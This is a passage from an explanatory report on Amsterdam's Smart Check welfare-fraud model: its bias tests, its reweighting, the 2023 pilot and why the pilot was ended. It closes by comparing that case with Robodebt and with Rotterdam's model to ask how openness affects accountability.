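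Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a form of additive model, so a person could see how much each input contributed to a score. It used 15 inputs, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56, and staff made all the final decisions.

Amsterdam was much more open than Rotterdam or the Australian government. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city immediately complied with a records request in January 2023, while the model was still in development. The city also added Smart Check to a public register of algorithms. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals to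 some extent, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

Amsterdam also consulted people the model would affect. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients and advocates. Its advice led the city to drop age and several other inputs. But in March 2022 the Participation Council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued, and told the elected city council about the pilot only in the month it planned to start. The Participation Council was a weak accountability forum because it could question the city but had no power to stop it.

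The city first ran the model on past applications, without affecting the applicants. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much a finding of bias depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
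| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

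To correct the bias by nationality, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. They did the reverse for applications that had not needed investigation. The gap almost disappeared, but parents became even more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged. The city missed this because it had not checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, also warned that balancing broad groups could leave smaller ones, such as migrant women, worse off.

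In 2023 the city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse, and from April to July according to the city's register.) The model was again biased, but in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation.

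Some of the gap between women and men may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men, the difference would be 22%. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 8% of the time if the model treated both groups equally. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city couldn't "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, which seems fair.

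Lighthouse thinks the model flagged too many people partly because the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher cut-off could have fixed the over-flagging, but the reversed bias was harder to explain. The model had learned from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that their labels were open to subjective interpretation. The opacity may therefore have moved from the model to the human judgements behind its training data, since anyone could see how an applicant's assets affected her score but not why a caseworker had once considered a similar application suspicious.

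De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, refused and ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify using an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

The bias continued after the pilot ended because the city went back to the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

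The public record of the experiment is also misleading. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still states that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff do. Someone who read only this entry would not learn why the city abandoned the model.

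### What the comparison can prove

| | Robodebt | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A debt | A ranking for investigation | A flag for investigation |
| Could people follow the model? | Yes, once they knew the method | No | Mostly |
| What could outsiders see during live use? | Very little of the calculation | Very little | The register entry, and documents on request |
| What did affected people learn? | That they owed money, but not how the department had calculated it | Often not even whether the model had flagged them | The plan, through their representatives, more than a year before the pilot |
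| Who found the fault? | Government lawyers, then recipients, journalists, welfare groups and the tribunal | Auditors and the city, then journalists in more detail | The city, then journalists |
| Time in live use | Over four years | About four years | A few months |
| Main consequences | Refunds, an official inquiry, corruption findings and two settlements | The city withdrew the model | The city ended the pilot |

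Robodebt and Rotterdam's model both lasted about four years, although one was far simpler than the other. Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, was readable and open to outsiders, and lasted only a few months. This fits the idea that secrecy delays the discovery of faults more than complexity does, but there are other explanations. Smart Check was a pilot that the city had planned to evaluate, while the other two were in regular use. Dutch officials had also seen a scandal over childcare benefits bring down the national government in 2021, while Australian ministers publicly defended Robodebt after its problems became known.

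The comparison also lacks a complex model that was open to outsiders from the start, so nobody can separate the effect of Amsterdam's openness from the effect of its readable model. The stakes differed too. Robodebt billed people directly, while the Dutch models selected people for investigation and staff made the final decision.

These systems are also not typical. Robodebt is well known because it failed so badly. Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries and focused on Rotterdam because that city disclosed the most, not because its system was especially unusual. The comparison leaves out systems that worked well or failed without anyone noticing.

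Three cases can still refute claims about what always happens. Robodebt shows that a simple rule isn't enough to make a government answerable. Rotterdam shows that outsiders can usefully examine a complex model, and Amsterdam shows that a readable model can turn out to be unfair even with consultation and bias tests. To estimate how often such things happen, researchers would need to compare many agencies that do the same job with different models and levels of disclosure, including agencies whose systems never made the news.
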